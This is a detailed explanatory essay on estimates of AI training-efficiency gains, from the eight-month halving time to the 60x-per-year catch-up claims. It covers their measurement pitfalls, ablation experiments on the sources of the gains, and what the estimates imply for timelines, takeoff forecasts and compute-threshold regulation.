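# Why measured trends in AI efficiency matter for timelines, takeoff forecasts and compute governance

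## What an efficiency trend measures and where forecasts and rules use it

Developers train large artificial intelligence (AI) models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations over text and other data, and each year they need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance. The Chinese company Alibaba released the model Qwen2.5-72B and, about seven and a half months later, the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Aaron Scher (2025) calculated that the newer model took roughly a tenth as much computation to train. The plain "base" versions of the two models scored almost the same on standard tests, and the finished version of the newer model, which reasons at length before it answers, scored well above the older one.

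Forecasters turn comparisons like this into a yearly rate. Lawmakers also depend on that rate, whether or not they mention it, when they write rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation. Nobody knows the rate well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold reduction per year. Later estimates run as high as a sixtyfold reduction per year. Part of that spread is noise, and part arises because people use the same name for different measurements.

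### Terms and arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest known training run, according to the research institute Epoch AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the amount of training data. A model with half the parameters trained on twice as much text therefore takes about as much compute to train. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's report on its own models, compares them by parameters. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-72B on 10 of 15 tests with less than half as many parameters, but this doesn't show that it took less compute to train.

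An efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Papers often call it the compute-equivalent gain. For the base versions of Scher's two Qwen models it is about ten. The halving time expresses the same thing as a duration, the time in which the required compute falls by half:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor)

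A gain of 3 times a year corresponds to a halving time of 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months. Conversely, the yearly gain is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the halving time in months, so a halving every eight months is a gain of about 2.8 times a year.

For the Qwen pair, the arithmetic gives a gain of about 40 times a year, or a halving time of 2.3 months. But one pair of models is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give an absurd example in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a gain of more than 200 million times. The figure is so large because two developers with different habits happened to release models close together.

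Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since last year, a run of 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. An earlier Epoch analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, recommended a figure of 4 to 5. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year.

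The growth rates of the two factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Software, meaning every efficiency gain that does not come from hardware, accounts for ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41%, of the growth.

| Efficiency gain per year | Halving time | Growth of effective compute per year, with compute growing 5× | Share supplied by software |
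|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 10× | 30% |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 15× | 41% |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 25× | 50% |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 50× | 59% |

Uncertainty about compute matters much less here than uncertainty about software. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4x to 6x a year, and across that range the 41% changes only to between 38% and 44%.

Logarithms are also the natural unit for another reason. When Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single capability score, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They write this as

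C = k × ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F the training compute, k the slope of the line and b the quality of the methods. Suppose better methods raise b by some amount Δb. A developer can then reach the old score with e^(Δb/k) times less compute, and that factor is the efficiency gain. A developer who keeps compute the same gets a score higher by Δb instead. Anson Ho describes a case of this kind in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, the company's model of 2020, and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

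The equation also gives the increase in capability from an efficiency gain at fixed compute. With the average slope of 0.168 that Ho, Denain and colleagues found, a threefold efficiency gain adds about 0.18 points on their scale. GPT-5 scored 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5, so a threefold gain equals about a third of that difference and a tenfold gain about two thirds.

All this assumes that better methods shift the line without changing its slope. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggest that some gains grow with the amount of compute. If so, no single factor describes those gains at every scale.

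### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Measuring it requires each model's release date, test score and estimated training compute. Frontier progress means the gains that let the best-resourced developers reach capabilities nobody has reached, and it is much harder to measure. As Scher explains, measuring it would require knowing how the methods of 2012 would have performed with far more compute than anyone used in 2012. Researchers usually get around this by training models with the old methods at several affordable sizes and extrapolating.

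The two rates can differ a good deal because a follower knows the goal is reachable, often knows roughly how the leader got there, and can use the leader's model.

This last advantage is called distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT while using about 3% of BERT's training compute, a gain of over thirty times. But the 3% leaves out the teacher. Add BERT's own training and the total comes to 103% of the original cost, so whoever trains the first model of its kind saves nothing. Ho puts the limit this way: if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its result with much less, yet it gives nobody a way to spend 10^25 FLOP and get a more capable model. The student learns to imitate its teacher, and at the frontier there is no stronger teacher to imitate.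 (The line is not perfectly clean. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.)

Researchers disagree about whether to count distilled models. Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because they wanted to measure how capability relates to the compute used in the final training run. They concede that developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Scher calls the exclusion unprincipled, since developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. He seems right about catch-up, though he notes that a leader can refuse access to its models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. The exclusion makes sense for forecasting the frontier. Multiplying a catch-up rate of 60 by compute growth of 5 would imply that effective compute grows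 300-fold a year, which would credit leading developers with compute savings that only their imitators get.

Falling hardware prices help the imitators further. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish better chips, which buy more operations per dollar, from better algorithms, which need fewer operations. Between 2012 and 2019, for example, algorithms alone cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, by 97.7%, a factor of more than 40, or about 1.7 a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the money needed to match a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year.

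When efficiency improves, more developers can afford a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer also gets more from the same budget, which they call the performance effect. Because this includes the developers with the largest budgets, Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

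Qwen3-30B-A3B was cheap to train, but Scher notes that it costs more to use than its predecessor. Its price per token (a word or part of a word) is similar, but it produces many more tokens per answer. A model can therefore become more efficient in training while becoming less efficient in inference (running the trained model). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls one model more efficient than another if it needs less training *or* inference compute for the same performance, so readers have to check which of the two a given number describes.

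The distinction between training and inference compute matters more now that developers train models to reason at length. These models can score higher by using more compute when they run, and the training total doesn't include that compute. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort, and he acknowledges that this makes recent models look more efficient to train. He doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risk, because a single task costs little. In one study, language models produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. A commenter on his post replied that running costs do matter for the tasks on which AI is economically useful today. How much they matter depends on the number of tasks. A cost of $24 per success won't stop a criminal, but a company that wants AI to do the work of thousands of researchers has to pay for all the tokens that work requires.

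### Gains from algorithms and gains from data

The older literature calls the whole trend "algorithmic progress", but that name is too narrow. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts any improvement in algorithms, data quality or training techniques that lets a model reach the same capability with less computation. A new network design, such as the transformer used in today's language models, is a gain from algorithms. Filtering poor text out of a training set and generating synthetic examples of the tasks a model should learn are gains from data. A study that compares finished models over time measures the combined effect of these gains and cannot easily separate them.

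Ho suspects that data accounts for most of the gains. If he is right, they may spread differently from algorithms, because a competitor can copy a published algorithm almost for free but often has to pay for good data every time. Ho points to Surge AI, a data supplier with revenue of over $1 billion. Data also makes progress harder to measure, since developers can target it at the tasks that benchmarks test, and scores then rise faster than ability elsewhere. This makes Ho slightly more doubtful of the fast estimates, but not much more, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

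### Where the rate enters forecasts and rules

A timeline is a forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive. One common approach is to guess how much training compute the capability would need with today's methods, then project when effective compute will reach that amount. If that amount is 1,000 times the current level and compute grows fivefold each year, developers reach it in 4.3 years with no efficiency gain, about 2.6 years if efficiency triples each year, and about 1.8 years if it improves tenfold each year. The efficiency rate in such a model may come from a distant field. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* interactive model starts from 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (about 2.5 times), a figure measured on computer vision, and lets the user adjust it for the difference between image recognition and the systems being forecast.

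Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, a research organisation, considers whether AI systems that do AI research could improve software fast enough to keep speeding up their own progress without more hardware. The answer depends heavily on the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Forecasters estimate these returns by dividing past growth in the logarithm of efficiency by past growth in the logarithm of research effort. If efficiency really grew tenfold a year rather than threefold, the estimate roughly doubles and may rise above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress.

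A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. The threshold stays fixed while the capability it stands for takes less compute to reach. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a developer can match today's threshold model with about 1/80 of the compute after four years; at 10-fold a year, the fraction is 1/10,000. The relevant rate is that of catch-up progress, including distillation, because regulators are concerned with who else can build the same model. Bengio and colleagues warn regulators that equivalent capabilities could need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030 if efficiency keeps improving at the upper end of current estimates, which they give as 2- to 6-fold a year. That warning seems too mild given their own figures, because 6-fold a year compounds to about 1,300-fold in four years, while a 100-fold reduction over the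 same period needs only about 3-fold a year.

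## The estimate of a halving every eight months, and later estimates

Many of the forecasts and policy papers that assume a threefold annual efficiency gain take the figure, directly or indirectly, from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. That study covers only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so the study leaves out the fine-tuning and reasoning training that developers now add afterwards. The threefold gain is therefore a historical estimate for one stage of training, although people often use it as the current rate for the whole process.

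### How the 2024 study reached its figure

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues needed a test that researchers had used for a decade without much change. They chose perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, on two collections of Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. About 231 of these models had the score, publication date, parameter count and training data size that the analysis required. They used no more than three models from any one paper, since a batch of near-identical variants would have made the result look more certain than it was.

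They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the error (the logarithm of perplexity), N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and E the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants to estimate. They added progress over time by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. A 2020 model then counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Because training compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

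The equation can take many forms, such as one with separate constants for each text collection. The researchers tried about 90 and compared them by cross-validation, fitting the equation to every model but one, predicting the result for the one left out, and repeating this for each model. The version they preferred explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results, but versions in which the exponents α and β change over time did almost as well. In those versions the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute, so the researchers could not determine from the data whether one yearly rate applies at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues later investigated this question with experiments.

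The March 2024 preprint gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a yearly gain of 2.7 times, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues revised the figures in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Their preferred equation gives 6.1 months, and the median across the different forms of the equation is 7.5 months. The published abstract still gives a halving time of about eight months, but now with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months, or a gain of 1.5 to 64 times a year. They say in a footnote that they doubt the very fast end of that range.

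Some later publications have kept the narrower interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for its range of 2 to 6 times a year, which is the preprint's interval expressed as a yearly rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) also uses a halving time of 8.4 months, with the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Others use only the central estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the product down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. It mentions a newer estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would raise the product to 22.5.

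An appendix to the published study directly compares models that predicted text about equally well. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For a second reference model, ALiBi, it halved every 16.6 months. These rates mean efficiency improved by factors of only 2.0 and 1.7 a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues don't rely on these estimates because each comparison uses so few models, but the results show that matching models directly need not give a faster rate than fitting an equation.

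### Statistical models and lines on a graph

Later researchers have used both kinds of method. With a statistical model, they write an equation that links capability, compute and date, and fit it to data from all the AI models at once. With the other method, which Anson Ho calls "lines on a graph" in an essay for Epoch AI, they pick a capability level, find the AI models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measure how fast the minimum compute falls.

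Ho, Denain and colleagues tried both in 2025 on their combined capability scale. For their main estimate, they estimated k, the slope between compute and capability, from three families of Meta's models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because models within a family share algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. They then calculated b, the quality of the methods, for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. With an average k of 0.168, that rise implies an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

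The result depends heavily on those three families, which have four models each. Llama and Llama 2 give 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Llama 3.1 has a lower slope (0.12, against 0.18 and 0.20), and if compute adds less capability, software must account for more of the observed rise. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also made two estimates without using the families. Drawing one slope through all models, regardless of date, gave 2.7 times a year, but newer models have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the gains from software to compute. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and date together gave 20. Estimates from the same dataset and capability scale therefore range from 2.7 to 20 times a year, depending on how researchers separate the effect of more compute from that of better software,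 when both rose over the same period.

Scher thinks three families are too few and prefers to fit trend lines. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averages ten benchmarks. For scores from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, he looked for the record-setting models of 2023 to 2025. On the median line, compute falls by a factor of 16 a year. He also took a weighted mean of the slopes, using weights he chose by judgement, and got 57, which he rounds to 60.

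The line for a score of 45, where the required compute falls 30,000-fold a year, accounts for much of the difference between 16 and 57. Without it, the weighted mean drops to about 25. The lines for scores of 30 to 45 also cover less than nine months each, so their yearly figures extrapolate beyond the data. Three lines, for scores of 5, 15 and 20, run for more than two years, and they show compute falling by factors of 16, 11 and 9 a year. All three start with GPT-4, partly because some older and weaker models lack a compute estimate or an index score. Starting a line for a low score with a model that used as much compute as GPT-4 makes the later reductions look too large. The line for a score of 20 probably avoids this problem, because GPT-4 was probably the first model to reach that score. It includes eight models over 28 months and falls by a factor of 8.6 a year, which is perhaps the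 best single figure in the study and is far below the one in the title.

Scher's overall estimate is lower than 60, at 20 times a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Alongside it, he predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 on the index with about a twentieth of the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Any saving between twofold and 200-fold would fall within his interval, so the prediction is a weak test. He also expected the index to change its mix of benchmarks, which would make the prediction harder to settle.

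Ho's essay also lists an estimate of 3 times a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who needed a rate for a forecast of AI progress under slower compute growth. Ho's own best guess, which also counts post-training, is 10 times a year. Some ranges in the table are confidence intervals, some show the spread between lines or model families, and the 80% intervals are personal judgements.

| Source | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
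|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, preprint | Statistical model, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, published version | The same, across forms of the equation | about 3× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, as listed by Ho | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | Slope from three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
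| Ho, Denain and colleagues, variant | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, variant | Lines on a graph, median | 10× | 2–400× (across lines) |
| Scher, median | Lines on a graph | 16× | 2–30,000× (across lines) |
| Scher, weighted mean | Lines on a graph | about 60× | the same lines |
| Scher, overall view | Judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Ho, overall view | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

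### Sources of error and their direction

All these measurements define software progress as the AI progress left over after accounting for growth in compute, so any mistake about compute causes an error in the software estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

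Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it, and mistakes are common. When the rate comes from lines on a graph, these mistakes tend to push it up, because the method looks for the model that used the least compute at each level and so tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200 times a year because of a couple of wrong entries in the database. Random errors also raise the rate estimated by a statistical model, since they flatten the measured slope between compute and capability, and more of the progress is then attributed to software. Leaving out models that have no compute estimate can push the rate in either direction. OpenAI's o1 plausibly reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and if so, the line for that level starts too high and falls too fast. A recent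 low-compute model missing from the other end would make the line fall too slowly.

Having few models per line adds more noise than bias, but the noise is enormous. Scher's line for a score of 10 rests on three models and falls by a factor of 70 a year. When he left out one record-setter at a time, the yearly factor ranged from 1.15 to about 10 million. Grok 4 and GPT-5, the pair from the previous section, were released one month apart, so their fivefold saving becomes a yearly factor of 5^12, or 244 million. Over six months, the same saving would give a yearly factor of 25. If the true saving were 2.5-fold, which is well within the error of such estimates, the one-month gap would give about 60,000. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 among them, his line for a score of 50 fell by a factor of more than 10^16 a year. Such extreme results distort a median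 across lines much less than a mean.

The 2024 equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, the fitted equation attributes to data some improvements that came from methods, and so underestimates progress over time. But a laboratory with better methods may collect less data because it is already ahead, in which case the equation attributes too little to data and overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with true growth of 45% a year, and obtained estimates of 16.5% when the correlation between data and methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

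One clue suggests that the published rate is too fast. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent β on data is around 0.37, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained about 0.04. The rate of progress in the use of data is the yearly improvement divided by β, so Whitfill's preliminary conclusion is that they overstated it about ninefold. The correction divides the growth rate by nine, not the yearly factor. If it held for compute as a whole, a gain of 2.7 times a year would shrink to 1.12 times, with a halving time of more than six years.

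Ho concedes that the objection could be devastating for his result. Still, 1.12 times a year seems too slow. The direct comparisons in the study's appendix, which don't use β, give 1.7 to 2.0 times a year, and Ho derives 2 to 5 times a year from the improvement between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Whitfill says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and he recommends experiments in which a researcher can vary compute and methods independently. Using Llama families, as was done in 2025, partly solves the problem because methods hardly vary within a family, but the estimate then depends on twelve models.

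Leaving out post-training compute makes recent models appear to have used less compute than they did, which raises the apparent rate. Scher believes that post-training adds less than 10% to the compute of the vast majority of his models, though much more for Grok 4. The 2024 estimate is too low if read as a rate for all of training, because it leaves out the gains from post-training, which may be large. Ho estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks, and that individual post-training techniques usually bring gains of 5 to 30 times. There is too little public data to turn these one-off gains into a yearly trend.

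Training aimed at benchmarks also inflates the rate, but perhaps not by much. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks on which large developers publish their scores with benchmarks those developers ignore. Models scored 0.12 capability points higher on the first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it equals a total factor of about 2 in compute, spread over the years in which the practice developed.

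Including distilled models should also raise the estimated rate, because their compute totals leave out the teacher's compute. Yet when Ho, Denain and colleagues put the known distilled models back into their data, their main estimate fell from 6× a year to 5×. This is weaker evidence against a distillation effect than it seems, because some of the models treated as undistilled may also have had teachers.

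### A fast catch-up rate beside a slower frontier rate

Scher offers his figure as a catch-up rate, and it can be right even if the frontier moves more slowly. The first developer to reach a capability may use a lot of compute because nobody has yet learned to do it with less. Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach an index score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later at the same capability level, used far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, though software did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Later developers can avoid the leader's waste, which, like distillation, reduces the compute they need to catch up without moving the frontier.

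The two figures also cover different periods and different work. The threefold rate describes pre-training up to 2023, while Scher's describes models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the benefits of post-training. The figures are therefore compatible, but that doesn't make 60 a good estimate of catch-up. Ho, Denain and colleagues provide a rough comparison from a single dataset. They found about 6 times a year among leading models and a median of 10 for the lines. Their main analysis leaves out known distilled models, so the comparison may understate the advantage of followers. Even so, most of the gap between 10 and 60 seems to come from noise and the choice of weights.

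The trend in the cost of running models also favours the lower figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis of what users pay for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. After the effect of cheaper hardware is removed, algorithmic progress lowered that price 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The analysis does not cover training costs, and Scher counts the trend in running costs as a small reason to lower his estimate.

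In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the best score attainable at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted this limit to older models and checked it against newer ones. The limit still held on four of six tasks, with an error below 2%, but it kept rising in mathematical reasoning. If efficiency had improved 16-fold a year on all tasks, newer models should have exceeded the old limit on most of them, unless scores were already too close to the maximum for the improvement to show.

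Recent policy work has nonetheless begun to cite the whole range of estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts efficiency gains at 3 to 60 times a year, combining a pre-training rate that ends in 2023, one researcher's judgement about all of training, and a catch-up rate for the two years after 2023. If a government set its limit on training compute at a hundredth of what it takes to train a dangerous model today, that margin would last 4.2 years at 3 times a year, under 14 months at 60 times, and a little over two years at 8.6 times, the rate of Scher's longest reliable line.

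## Experiments on what caused the gains

The estimates in the previous section all come from models that laboratories had already built, in which compute, algorithms and data changed together. Researchers can separate these causes by training models and changing one thing at a time. Gundlach and colleagues did this for algorithms in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, a figure from the 2024 study that estimated the eight-month halving time. In small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They argue that most of the rest comes from two changes that save more compute in larger training runs.

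### Removing components from a small Transformer

In an ablation experiment, a researcher removes or reverts one component of a working system and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters that used the components now standard in language models. They reverted these components one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error in predicting text.

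Most of the effects were small. The largest, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, from after each layer to before it. The optimizer AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters during training, gave a factor of 1.67 over an older rule. A newer way of encoding the position of each word gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05.

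Forecasters usually assume that such gains multiply. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the architecture that preceded the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete old system with the complete new one, the gain was only 7.9-fold. For the newer Transformer components alone, the product is 3.55 and the measured combined gain is 1.33. To explain the shortfall, they offer the analogy that a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved.

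The size of the shortfall depends on how it is estimated. Curves fitted across many model sizes give the combined figures of 7.9 and 1.33. Individual training runs give 5.9 and 2.7, and 2.7 is not far below the predicted 3.55.

A test on a larger model also found modest gains. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) describes experiments by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago on a 165-million-parameter model. Three improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5x. One of them, FlashAttention, makes better use of the hardware without reducing the number of operations, so it wouldn't count as a gain if efficiency is measured in FLOP.

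### LSTMs, Transformers and the Chinchilla correction

Since the gains in small models were far too small, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether they increase with scale. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, developers commonly used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory. A Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. The researchers trained both kinds at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the lowest error reached with each amount of compute:

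L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the error, C is the training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the estimated unavoidable error. The exponent α measures how quickly error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM. Changing the optimizer also made little difference. Of the changes tested at several scales, only the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer changed the exponent much.

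Because the slopes differ, the efficiency gain depends on scale. To match a Transformer's error, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The gain is the ratio between the two amounts of compute, so it grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, and every tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. As the Transformer's compute rises from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP, the gain would grow more than 200-fold without any new invention.

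The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any additional compute for larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that parameters and data should grow about equally. With 100 times more compute, Kaplan's rule gives about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data, while the Chinchilla rule gives roughly ten times as much of each.

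Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla study's equation, rather than training models, to calculate how much compute this mistake wastes. By this calculation, Kaplan's rule wastes little compute at 10^18 or 10^20 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP, it takes about 3.4 times as much compute as the Chinchilla rule to get the same result, and at 10^23 about 7 times as much. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher, suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became huge.

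Gundlach and colleagues combine these estimates with the growth in compute of leading models. In the current version of their paper (November 2026), the total gain is about 3,360-fold by 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla correction contributes a factor of about 3.7, which leaves roughly 340 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.7, which matches 1.33 for the newer Transformer components multiplied by 2, a figure from earlier literature, for mixture-of-experts. In that design, each token passes through only part of the network.

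Two essays that discuss the paper quote larger numbers from an earlier version. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives a gain of over 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP and a rate of 2.23 times a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives 21,400 for 2017 to 2025. Much of the difference comes from the later end date. The earlier version's figure for 2023 was 6,930, so the revision roughly halved the comparable estimate.

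The revised total is still about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The gap may be wider, because halving every eight months compounds to a factor of about 93,000 over eleven years, 28 times the revised total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small innovations could account for some of the gap.

### The rate depends on the reference algorithm

The reference algorithm is the older method against which researchers measure an efficiency gain. If gains are the same at every scale, changing the reference changes the total gain but not the yearly rate. If gains vary with scale, the choice of reference can determine the yearly rate.

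Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last and otherwise identical. The efficiency of this series improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind at each larger scale. It doesn't improve when measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because the gain over them is twofold at every scale. Extending the LSTM-based trend for ten years would give a forecast gain of about 130-fold, but a developer who already trains mixture-of-experts models would still need as much compute to reproduce today's model as they do now.

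The published yearly rates may include some of this effect. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledged that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but lacked the data to test this. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that the 2024 estimate might avoid the problem because its dataset contains many models trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute. If later models had been no better than earlier ones of the same size, the estimated progress should have been zero. The commenter concedes that the results are very noisy because date and compute rose so closely together.

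### Doubts about the extrapolation and the baselines

The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the total for 2023 applies to models trained with around 10^22. Ho describes a similar extrapolation in the earlier version as heroic. The fitted exponents have very narrow confidence intervals, at most ±0.001, but these only describe how well the curves fit the small models, not whether the curves hold at 100,000 times the compute.

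Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the error at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. The total gain then ranges from a factor of 485 to a factor of 35,860. Over eleven years, this is a yearly gain of only 1.8 to 2.6 times. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest source of gains across this range, so the experiments support the paper's explanation better than its exact total.

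The LSTM had only a single layer. In a separate check, a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size tested and had a lower exponent, so the single-layer version was a fair choice for small models. It is harder to say whether it is fair at 10^22 FLOP, because very few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, while the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Individual settings can also matter a lot. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, reduced the error of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues accept that more tuning might narrow the gap between the architectures or even change the slopes.

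The assumption that mixture-of-experts gives a constant gain of at most 2-fold looks weaker, because later studies found larger gains that grow with compute. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) found that the advantage over dense models grows with model size and training budget, and Forethought reads its results as a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from the developers of the Ling models, also reports a growing advantage in runs from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

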